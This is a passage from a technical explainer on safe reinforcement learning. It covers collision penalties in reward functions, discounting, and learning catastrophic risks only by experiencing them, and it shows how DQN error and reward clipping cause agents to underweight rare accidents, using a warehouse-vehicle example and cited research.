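The solution is about 0.835, so an agent maximising this reward would drive rather than stay put even if 16% of its attempts ended in a crash. On a route of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 0.11 km. Under the other reward function, the most cautious of the nine, the agent would accept one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this lower rate is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

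These figures rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven reward functions that favoured crashing was for a racing game. But the gap is too wide for better assumptions to close. The way designers choose rewards helps explain the gap. Knox and colleagues learned how the reward was designed for eight of the publications, and in all eight cases the designers had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent learned to behave acceptably. A penalty chosen that way reflects what made training work, which may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

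*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some driving rewards in which designers set the collision penalty by hand, and others in which the penalty scales with the damage or the speed of impact. It adds that standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics, don't define safety in a form that designers could turn into a reward.

More recent reward functions do little better on the same test. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the drive continue afterwards. A car that hits another vehicle once and still arrives therefore earns 0.25, while a parked car earns nothing. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each waypoint is worth 0.25, and the collision penalty depends on speed and on a randomly drawn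 weight. At 15 metres per second, the largest possible penalty is 2.5, the value of ten waypoints. For the heavier weights, a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses the waypoints it would have reached later. Both projects train drivers in simulation, where a collision harms nobody, but a policy moved to a real road would still trade collisions against progress at the same rate.

### When the agent stops moving

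Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties low. As Knox and colleagues explain, a heavy penalty can teach an agent, correctly, that it isn't yet good enough to drive, and the agent then settles on not moving. Suppose the warehouse vehicle can also wait at the junction for a reward of 0, and that early in training it steers so badly that it crashes on 1 trip in 100, even in aisle B. With the penalty at 1,990, the expected reward for aisle B is:

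$$0.99 \times 8 - 0.01 \times 1{,}990 \approx -12$$

Because waiting is better, the vehicle waits and practices driving only through random exploration. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a low penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves.

Too large a penalty can also do harm without stopping the agent altogether. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a controller to recover a skidding car while avoiding an obstacle. Raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate. The paper attributes this to an overly conservative policy.

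Even a skilled agent will stay parked if the penalty is high enough, because no real route is perfectly safe. If aisle B has a collision once in 100,000 trips, the agent takes aisle B for penalties between about 2,010 and 800,000 and stays at the junction for anything higher. An operator who insists on a collision risk of at most one in a million for aisle A implies a penalty of about 2 million. That is too high for even aisle B to be worth the risk, so an operator who still sends the vehicle out doesn't really hold that limit.

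Some operators would say that no number of deliveries justifies a collision. This preference violates continuity, and no finite penalty represents it exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for *lexicographic* objectives, in which a lower priority matters only when the higher ones are tied. But an agent that put avoiding collisions strictly first would stay at the dock and give up every delivery to reduce the collision risk from one in a billion to zero. Continuity is a reasonable condition for a business that accepts some risk.

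Whether a collision ends the episode matters as well as the size of the penalty. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the agent trained without an extra penalty for coming near the pillars reached a 100% collision rate. This was probably because the arm lost points at every step for its distance from the target, so crashing early stopped the losses. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars with a small penalty per step.

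### Discounting shrinks distant harm

So far the penalty has arrived immediately after the choice that caused it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 200 steps later is multiplied by $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, so a collision scored at −1,000 counts as about −134. Suppose aisle A pays its extra 2 points at once, but the collision it sometimes causes happens 200 steps later, perhaps because a badly stacked load falls. If the collision rate is 1 in 1,000, the delay raises the break-even penalty from about 2,000 to about 15,000.

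Several of the driving systems that Knox and colleagues examined made a decision every tenth of a second, so 200 steps lasted only 20 seconds. One of them used a discount factor of 0.9, so a crash two seconds ahead counted for 12% of its penalty. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. For agents trained with a discount, crashes late in a drive therefore weighed even less than the published penalties suggest.

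*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers how large a penalty must be to overcome this. In its setup, the environment is deterministic and the agent receives $-C$ at every step for ever once it enters an unsafe state. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. The agent might collect the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, until then, whereas a safe action might earn only the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action always ranks higher if:

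$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty $C$ must exceed 0.11 if harm follows an unsafe action by 10 steps, and 6.5 if it follows by 200. Designers who don't know this delay can't tell how large to make $C$.

A discount factor closer to 1 gives distant penalties more weight, but it also makes learning noisier because each estimate depends on more future steps. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) argues that researchers on risk-sensitive learning often treat the discount factor as a fixed setting, with little thought for its effect on the learned policy. The paper proposes a method that lets designers choose how to weight future rewards separately from how to treat risk.

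### What per-step rewards cannot express

The utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to a whole outcome, which in reinforcement learning is an entire sequence of states and actions. Q-learning requires that utility to be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step, but some sensible preferences can't be written as such a sum.

Suppose an operator values a shift at the square root of its total points, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. By the last trip, the vehicle has earned either 0 or 100 points, depending on how many orders came in. It then stands at the same junction either way, and chooses between a certain 8 points and a fifty-fifty chance of 20 or nothing. The expected utilities, without discounting, are:

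| Points so far | Certain 8 | 20 or nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.24 | Certain 8 |
| 100 | 10.39 | 10.48 | 20 or nothing |

The right choice depends on the running total. If the state contains only the vehicle's position and load, the table has one row for this junction and so one preferred action, which is wrong in one of the two cases. Changing the rewards for the last trip can't fix this.

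Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If two reward functions have the same discount factor, at least 0.5, and their returns rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no reward function can have a return equal to the square root, the logarithm, or any other standard risk-averse utility of another's return.

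The theorem has two limits. First, it concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any single policy, some reward function makes it optimal. Second, it covers sequences that may be impossible in a given environment. If each state can be reached by only one route, the state determines the agent's history, and designers can set the final rewards however they like. The two-aisle example has that structure, which is why a larger penalty was enough there. Skalse and Abate object that designers would need detailed knowledge of the environment to do this, and that the resulting reward would not encourage the same behaviour in other environments.

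Bowling and colleagues identify a fifth condition that preferences must satisfy besides the original four, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Roughly, an earlier event may scale the strength of a preference between two futures but can't reverse it. In the shift example, earning 100 points reverses the preference, so the condition fails. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) still cites these five as the conditions a preference must satisfy for a per-step reward to represent it.

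The remedy is to add the running total to the state. The reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of that total. On the last trip, a vehicle with 100 points would get 0.39 for the certain option and an average of 0.48 for the gamble, so it gambles. With no points, it would get 2.83 for the certain option and an average of 2.24 for the gamble, so it takes the certain option. Over the shift, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so ordinary risk-neutral Q-learning maximises what the operator wants. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops this idea under the name "stock" and shows that it lets dynamic programming solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

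The exponential utility is a special case because, without discounting, the agent doesn't need to track its past rewards. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) explains that this utility turns a sum of rewards into a product. Past rewards then multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. The agent does need an update rule that multiplies where Q-learning adds.

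*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises but does not settle the question of whether designers should want objectives that break the conditions. The square-root operator's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and break only the one about time. But an agent that respects those preferences may need a much larger table. If the total can take 1,000 different values, the table needs up to 1,000 entries where it had one, and the agent has to learn about collisions separately in each.

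## Why does the agent have to reach a catastrophic state before it learns to avoid it?

A Q-learning agent updates its estimate of an action's value only after taking the action and observing the result, so a penalty has no effect until the agent incurs it. Unless someone provides the information in advance, the agent can learn that an action is fatal only by taking it. Making the agent risk-averse wouldn't change this, and an agent that knew every danger in advance could still be risk-neutral.

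### No sample, no update

Suppose one of the warehouse's doors opens onto a two-metre drop, and driving through it always wrecks the vehicle, for a reward of −1,000. Because the outcome is certain, any agent with an accurate estimate of the reward would avoid the door, whatever its attitude to risk. But the table's entry for driving through the door starts at a number the designers chose, often 0, and doesn't change until the agent drives through it.

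A DQN gives a value to every action, including those the agent has never tried, by generalising from similar inputs. If the door looks like others that lead to deliveries, the network may value it at close to 10. Training doesn't correct this estimate, because it reduces the error only on transitions in the replay buffer, which contains no wreck until the agent has had one.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) points out that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, and warns that epsilon-greedy exploration could make a robot helicopter crash constantly. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit a post to learn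 not to hit posts. Keeping the car away from posts during training would prevent the damage, but the car would not learn to avoid them. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a notorious contradiction" in learning by trial and error.

The starting values affect how soon the accident happens. If every entry starts at 20, more than any real return in the warehouse, untried actions look better than tried ones, and the agent soon drives through the door. If every entry starts at −1,000, the agent avoids the door, but it also avoids everything else it hasn't tried, including an aisle with a reward of 10. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat unexplored ones optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. It also argues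 that very little prior knowledge may be enough to explore more safely, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

### Risk aversion doesn't supply the missing data

In the two-aisle example, an agent that gets through its first 1,000 trips in aisle A without a collision, as about 37% of agents would, has seen the same reward of 10 every time. Every measure of risk it might calculate from that experience is wrong:

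| Measure for aisle A | From 1,000 uneventful trips | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8.99 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 31.9 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of outcomes | 10 | −91 |
| Worst outcome | 10 | −1,000 |

An agent that ranked the aisles by CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, would take aisle A on the next trip, and so would an agent that looked only at the worst outcome. If these two agents knew the true probabilities, they would take aisle B without first having a collision. A risk-neutral agent would take aisle A in either case. Changing the risk measure and providing the missing information therefore solve different problems, and an agent may need both.

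Measuring danger separately from reward doesn't help either. García and Fernández describe earlier work that defined a state's risk as the probability that a run starting there ends in an "error state", one that causes damage or injury. If an agent learns this probability from its own experience and its estimates start at zero, the estimates stay at zero until it enters an error state.

Caution about model uncertainty looks more promising, because an agent could treat its lack of data about an untried action as a reason to avoid it. To do so, it must already consider it possible that the action is harmful. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chooses between two options without knowing whether its world is safe or risky. It doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities and ranks the options by their value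 in the worse case. The paper compares it with ordinary Bayesian agents, some of which start with a 1% probability that the world is risky, when the correct figure is 99%. The cautious agent doesn't need the correct figure, but its designers had to include the risky world among its hypotheses.

This kind of caution can also prevent learning. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) examines an agent that ranks actions by a low estimate of their value, taken from the range it considers plausible. In one example, the agent would learn nothing from a safe action but would learn how the environment works from another. It takes the safe action, so its beliefs don't change, and it makes the same choice again. The paper calls this a "self-confirming trap", in which the agent can forgo a better action indefinitely.

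### How a warning spreads backwards

Even after an accident, the agent may have learned nothing that helps it at the point where it could have avoided the accident. Suppose a steep ramp leads from a junction to the drop. Once on the ramp, the vehicle can't stop or turn, so it rolls through three sections and over the edge. The table already holds the correct value of −2 for the long way round, but 0 for everything on the ramp. To keep the arithmetic simple, rolling gives a reward of 0, there is no discounting, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

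The vehicle enters the ramp because 0 is better than −2. At each section, the target uses the estimate for the next one, which is still 0, so the first accident changes only the entry for section 3. Each later accident carries the penalty back by one more step:

| After accident | Enter the ramp | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
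| 3 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 4 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The agent wrecks the vehicle four times before it takes the long way round. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimated value for entering the ramp is only −0.1 after the fourth accident and doesn't fall below −2 until the seventh. If the ramp were longer, the agent would have more accidents before learning to avoid it.

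A DQN can learn from as few as one accident, because repeated training on the stored transitions can carry the penalty back to the junction, but replay cannot reduce the number to zero. The network may also forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, report that deep agents tend to return to catastrophic states periodically because of this forgetting.

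Q-learning passes a low value back from a section only if every action in that section is bad. If the vehicle could reverse out of section 3, the target for section 2 would use the value of reversing, and the −1,000 for rolling on would not affect it. This target is correct for a vehicle that always takes its best action, but a vehicle that explores will sometimes roll on instead.

### Cliff walking, Q-learning and SARSA

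Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows the harm of leaving exploration out of the target. The agent crosses a grid 4 cells high and 12 cells wide, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with epsilon at 0.1.

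The shortest path takes 13 moves along the edge of the cliff, for a return of −13. Q-learning learns this path, which is the best one for an agent that never moves at random. But during training, one move in ten is random, and one random move in four goes towards the cliff. The agent therefore has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the ten cells along the edge, or about 22% over the whole crossing. Its return during training averages about −50.

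An algorithm called SARSA does better during training, with an average return of about −25. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items that each update uses:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, including any random one, whereas Q-learning uses the best action by current estimates. SARSA is therefore *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Under that policy, each move along the edge has a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points, which is an expected loss of 2.5 points per move, or about 25 over ten moves. The route along the top row is only four moves longer. SARSA learns a path through the upper part of the grid because that path has a higher expected return for an agent that sometimes moves at random.

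SARSA is as risk-neutral as Q-learning, since both maximise an expected return. The two differ in the cliff example because Q-learning leaves the agent's own random moves out of the calculation, so the example doesn't demonstrate risk-neutrality. If epsilon shrank gradually to zero, both would settle on the path along the edge. If wind caused the falls, as in the ledge experiment by Clements and colleagues, Q-learning's targets would include them too. Like Q-learning, SARSA has to fall off the cliff to learn about it, since no target contains the −100 until the agent has taken that step.

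*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, showed the same difference between the Q-learning and SARSA updates in deep agents. In one environment, the agent can collect 50 points by reaching a gold coin. On the way, it can pick up 5 more by drinking whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9 and makes the coin hard to reach. Rainbow, an extended version of the DQN, drank the whisky because its target was calculated as if it would then go straight to the coin. With the SARSA update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

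### The island in AI Safety Gridworlds

Leike and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn a task without causing damage along the way. A robot had to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it lost 1 point per move. Stepping into the water broke the robot and ended the attempt. To make safe learning possible, the environment gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, which the agent was supposed to keep above zero throughout training.

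Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, an actor-critic agent, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times. The researchers explain that neither algorithm had a mechanism for treating the distance to the water as a limit, so both ignored it. Rainbow began training with entirely random moves and reduced its exploration rate to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. Less exploration might have meant fewer steps into the water, but it couldn't have guaranteed none, because the agents had no way to use the distance, which was their only advance warning.

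The experiment came early in research on safe exploration and tested agents not designed for the problem, but it did separate success at the task from safety during learning. The reward in this environment was identical to the designers' own measure of performance, so the agents' unsafe behavior did not come from a badly specified reward. An operator who saw only the finished policies would not have known that robots had been broken during training.

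### The limit on trying everything

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the agent keeps trying every action without limit. In the warehouse, one of those actions is driving through the door above the drop, so the guarantee holds only if the vehicle is wrecked, repaired and put back an unlimited number of times.

A more careful way of exploring doesn't remove the difficulty if the designers still want a guarantee for every possible environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for agents that are *strongly asymptotically optimal*. Such an agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy, with probability 1:

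$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\left[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return of the agent's policy from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the highest expected return possible from the same point. The condition must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is modest in one respect. It compares the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent stuck in a trap where no action can change its expected return counts as optimal.

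The theorem also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*, which is that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent's value ever closer to the maximum of 1. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world could lose it only by losing most of its other abilities.

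The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose that it gives up on some sequence of actions after $n$ attempts. Its experience so far is also consistent with a different environment, in which attempt $n+1$ brings the maximum reward for ever. If the agent never makes that attempt, it stays far from optimal in the other environment and breaks its guarantee. It must therefore repeat every sequence of actions without end, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most:

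$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts.

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent would be destroyed, and it doesn't apply directly to a DQN, because epsilon-greedy exploration isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It can miss events that become possible only at ever longer intervals. Designers can also give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step from one action. The other action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, or gives 0 forever. At the start, a single test raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, another test has an expected value of at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring.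 It may never find the better reward, but Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given the danger of exploring.

Later work shows that an agent needs outside information even when it has only one choice to make. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Imagine two such worlds with the actions swapped. The agent's first choice can't depend on which world it is in, so if it picks the left-hand action with probability $p$, it ends up in Hell with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

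An agent can get some of the missing information by asking a mentor for the right action, but this is not always enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that may also assume that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks at a steadily falling rate is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Such an agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero, without anyone resetting the environment.

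Other guarantees also start from knowledge that the agent didn't have to gain through accidents. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) examines how an agent can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and sorts earlier research by the assumption that makes this possible, such as a known safety constraint, a safe fallback action or a mentor. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn with no violations, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, if it knows one policy that meets the safety limit by a margin. If it knows only that such a policy exists, the guarantee weakens to a bounded amount of violation.

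*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes a set of states known to be safe and a limit $L$ on how fast safety can change with distance. If a state has a safety level of at least $l$, another state at distance $d$ must have a level of at least $l - Ld$. Suppose the safety level is the vehicle's distance from the drop, so that $L$ is 1, and the vehicle must stay at least 1 metre away. From a point 3 metres away, it can explore anywhere within 2 metres without risk. The agent can use this reasoning before its first accident, but only because the designers have specified what to measure and how quickly the measurement can change.

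### What a simulator must already contain

For dangers that designers understand well, the agent can have its accidents in a simulator, where they harm nobody. A simulated vehicle can drive off the ramp thousands of times, and the finished policy will take the long way round from its first day in the real warehouse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends simulated exploration because it leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since simulators can't capture many complex situations perfectly.

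A simulator can teach an agent to avoid a hazard only if it contains that hazard. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. A car trained there would drive confidently past a real ambulance instead of pulling over. The agent's description of its state must also distinguish the dangerous situation from the safe one. If a road looks the same to the car with or without an ambulance, the car can't learn to act differently in the two cases, however long it trains in simulation.

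Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulator state a *blind spot* if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that the agent can't distinguish from that state. No number of reports of acceptable actions can rule out a blind spot, because the action may be unacceptable in the next real situation that looks the same to the agent, though a single report of an unacceptable action is enough to identify one. Testing the trained agent in the real world therefore has the same problem as the 1,000 uneventful trips through aisle A.

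For chance risk, the simulator also needs roughly the right probabilities. Suppose the real collision rate in aisle A is 1 in 400, but forklifts cross less often in the simulator, so its rate is 1 in 5,000. Aisle A is then worth about 9.80 in the simulator but about 7.48 in reality. The agent learns to take aisle A, although aisle B, at 8, is better even on average. Longer training in the simulator doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of 9.80 more precise.

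Even when the simulator includes the hazard, the policy may fail in a slightly different layout. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over lava and then tested them with the bridge moved by one cell. The agents had learned to cross safely in the original layout, but in the new one Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) calls the wider problem the *sim-to-real gap*. Researchers often train robots in simulation because exploring in the real world is unsafe, but the simulated dynamics differ from the real ones, so the trained agents may fail to transfer.

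Designers can instead train a simulator on recordings of the real environment. Kazantzidis and colleagues do this for a racing car, and let a person drive in the learned simulator, where mistakes do no harm. The recordings must still contain enough information for the simulator to predict what happens in an accident. They could come from other vehicles, so the agent might not have to crash its own, but one of those other vehicles may already have crashed.

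*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows how a learned simulator can be wrong where accuracy matters. The task is to cross a space divided by a wall with one narrow gap, where the wind is complex. A simulator trained on initial data from random movement is inaccurate in the gap. The method identifies this weak region and collects more data there, and the simulator then predicts the wind correctly. In a real warehouse, collecting that data could mean sending a vehicle through the most dangerous aisle.

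## How can a deep Q-network fall short even of the expected return?

A risk-neutral agent weights a rare collision by its probability and penalty, but a DQN often gives it less weight than that. Many implementations limit how far one surprising outcome can move an estimate, and some also limit the size of rewards. The max in the target favours actions whose accidents the agent hasn't yet experienced, and the network can lose what it learned from an accident once the record of it leaves the replay buffer.

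### Error clipping

DeepMind's 2015 version of the DQN clipped the temporal-difference errors, so that an error of −1,000 moved the network no more than an error of −1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the reason as reducing sensitivity to large errors. Clipping the error has the same effect as replacing the squared loss with the *Huber loss*, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, define as:

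$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa \\ \kappa\left(|\delta| - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $\kappa$ (kappa) is a threshold, usually 1. When the error's magnitude is below $\kappa$, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the estimate grows with the error, as it does with squared loss. For larger errors, it stays at $\kappa$.

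Suppose the designers of the two-aisle warehouse leave the rewards at 10 and −1,000 and train with a threshold of 1. Let $q$ be the estimate for aisle A, somewhere between 9 and 10, and let $p$ be the collision probability. An uneventful trip pulls the estimate up by $10 - q$. A collision produces an error of about −1,010, which clipping reduces to −1. The estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

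$$(1-p)(10-q) = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 10 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the estimate is about 9.999, when the true expected value is 8.99. The penalty has dropped out of the formula, so a collision scored at −1,000,000 would give the same 9.999. For any $p$ below one half, the estimate stays above 9, and the agent prefers aisle A to the 8 points of aisle B:

| Collision probability in aisle A | True expected value | Estimate with clipped errors | Aisle the agent prefers |
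|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.99 | 9.999 | A |
| 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 9.99 | A |
| 1 in 10 | −91 | 9.89 | A |
| 4 in 10 | −394 | 9.33 | A |
| 6 in 10 | −596 | −999.3 | B |

An agent with correct Q-values would stop using aisle A once more than one trip in 505 ended in a collision. The agent with clipped errors keeps using it until collisions are more common than uneventful trips, because minimizing the Huber loss with a threshold this small gives a Q-value close to the median outcome.

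Clipping distorts the estimate much less when the harm is certain. If driving through a particular door always wrecks the vehicle, every error for that action lowers the estimate until it reaches −1,000, so clipping slows learning but doesn't change the final value. The distortion is serious when the same action usually goes well, as is typical with rare accidents.

Designers could avoid the bias by dividing all rewards by 1,010. The two outcomes in aisle A would then differ by exactly 1, so no error near the solution would exceed the threshold, and the estimate would settle at the mean. But the 0.99-point difference between the two aisles would shrink to about 0.001, which a neural network could easily get wrong.

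### Clipping in current software

The bias is built into widely used code. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn* applies the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 and has no setting to change it. Ray's RLlib library uses the Huber loss by default but lets designers choose squared error. CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)* describes an implementation that uses squared error.

Squared error doesn't remove the bias if the code clips elsewhere. CleanRL also shrinks the gradient, the combined adjustment to all the network's parameters, to a length of 0.5 whenever it is longer than that. If the network is replaced with a single number for aisle A and trained on batches of 32 trips, about 3% of batches contain a collision, and rescaling cuts the gradient for each of those from about 63 to 0.5. The estimate settles at about 9.99. In a real network the figure would depend on the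 other parameters, but rescaling would still reduce the influence of batches that contain collisions.

RLlib's default settings add *prioritised replay*, which draws transitions with large errors from the buffer more often. One might expect this to restore the weight of a collision. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that prioritised replay has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a different loss, which raises the error to the power:

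$$\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta$$

The original loss determines $\tau$ (tau), which is 2 for squared error and 1 for the part of the Huber loss above the threshold. The setting $\alpha$, here not the learning rate, controls how strongly sampling favours large errors, and $\beta$ controls how far the updates compensate for it. RLlib sets them to 0.6 and 0.4, which adds 0.36 to the power. Applied to aisle A with a 1-in-1,000 collision rate, the formula gives:

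| Loss | Sampling | Estimate for aisle A | Aisle the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Uniform | 8.99 | A |
| Huber | Uniform | 9.999 | A |
| Huber | Prioritised | 9.96 | A |
| Squared | Prioritised | 3.75 | B |

With the Huber loss, prioritised replay restores only a little of the weight missing from rare collisions, and the agent would keep using aisle A until the collision rate reached nearly one trip in ten. With squared error, prioritised replay overcorrects, and the agent takes the safe aisle. This caution is a side effect of the settings, because a rare reward of 1,000 points would get the same extra weight and the agent would then pursue it.

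### The case for robust losses

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) uses the cliff-walking task to explain one reason to choose a loss function that limits the influence of large errors. The agent only has to learn that stepping off the cliff is worse than stepping towards the goal, not the exact size of the penalty. Squared error makes the network use much of its limited capacity to predict that size, which can make its estimates for other states worse.

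This argument works for a cliff because the fall is certain. In aisle A, however, the size of the penalty matters because the right choice depends on the penalty multiplied by a small probability. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly suggest that the median may be a reasonable target in deep reinforcement learning because bootstrapped estimates are noisy. But a loss function that discounts outliers to limit the effect of errors in the network's own estimates will also discount real collisions.

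Patterson and colleagues propose a loss that averages the errors for each state before applying the Huber function, whereas a DQN applies the Huber function to each error and then averages. An accident therefore keeps its full weight in the average for its state, and only the trade-off between states changes. When the values are stored in a table, minimising this loss gives the true expected return. In one of their test problems, which has a 1% chance of ending immediately with a reward of −1,000, the new loss gave slightly more accurate values than squared error. The new loss is harder to minimise because the average error can't be calculated from a single sampled outcome, so the method must also learn an estimate of that average.

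They also note that nobody has worked out in general where the DQN's clipped update settles. The two-aisle calculation is possible because the task ends in the aisle and each aisle has its own estimate. The result could differ with shared parameters and a target network that keeps changing.

Most comparisons of the two losses have measured performance in games. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) found that squared error gave much better results than the Huber loss in every environment considered. On 60 Atari games, squared error with Adam, a newer optimiser for adjusting the parameters, did far better than the Huber loss with the original optimiser. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) found no such advantage. Game scores are weak evidence about rare accidents, so neither result settles which loss is safer. But they weaken the case for using the Huber loss just because it is standard.

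### Reward clipping

Reward clipping changes an outcome before the agent learns from it, whereas error clipping limits the outcome's effect on the estimate. DeepMind clipped rewards so that the same settings would work for every game, despite the very different scales of their scores. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. After clipping, every gain of 1 or more counts as 1 and every loss of 1 or more counts as −1, so the agent learns to maximise how often it gains rather than how much.

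In a warehouse, clipping makes a scraped rack and a fatal crash equally bad. Suppose one route scrapes a rack once in 100 trips, at a cost of 5, and another hits a worker once in 200 trips, at a cost of 1,000. Both pay 10 on other trips:

| Route | True expected value | Expected value after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapes a rack, 1 in 100 | 9.85 | 0.98 |
| Hits a worker, 1 in 200 | 4.95 | 0.99 |

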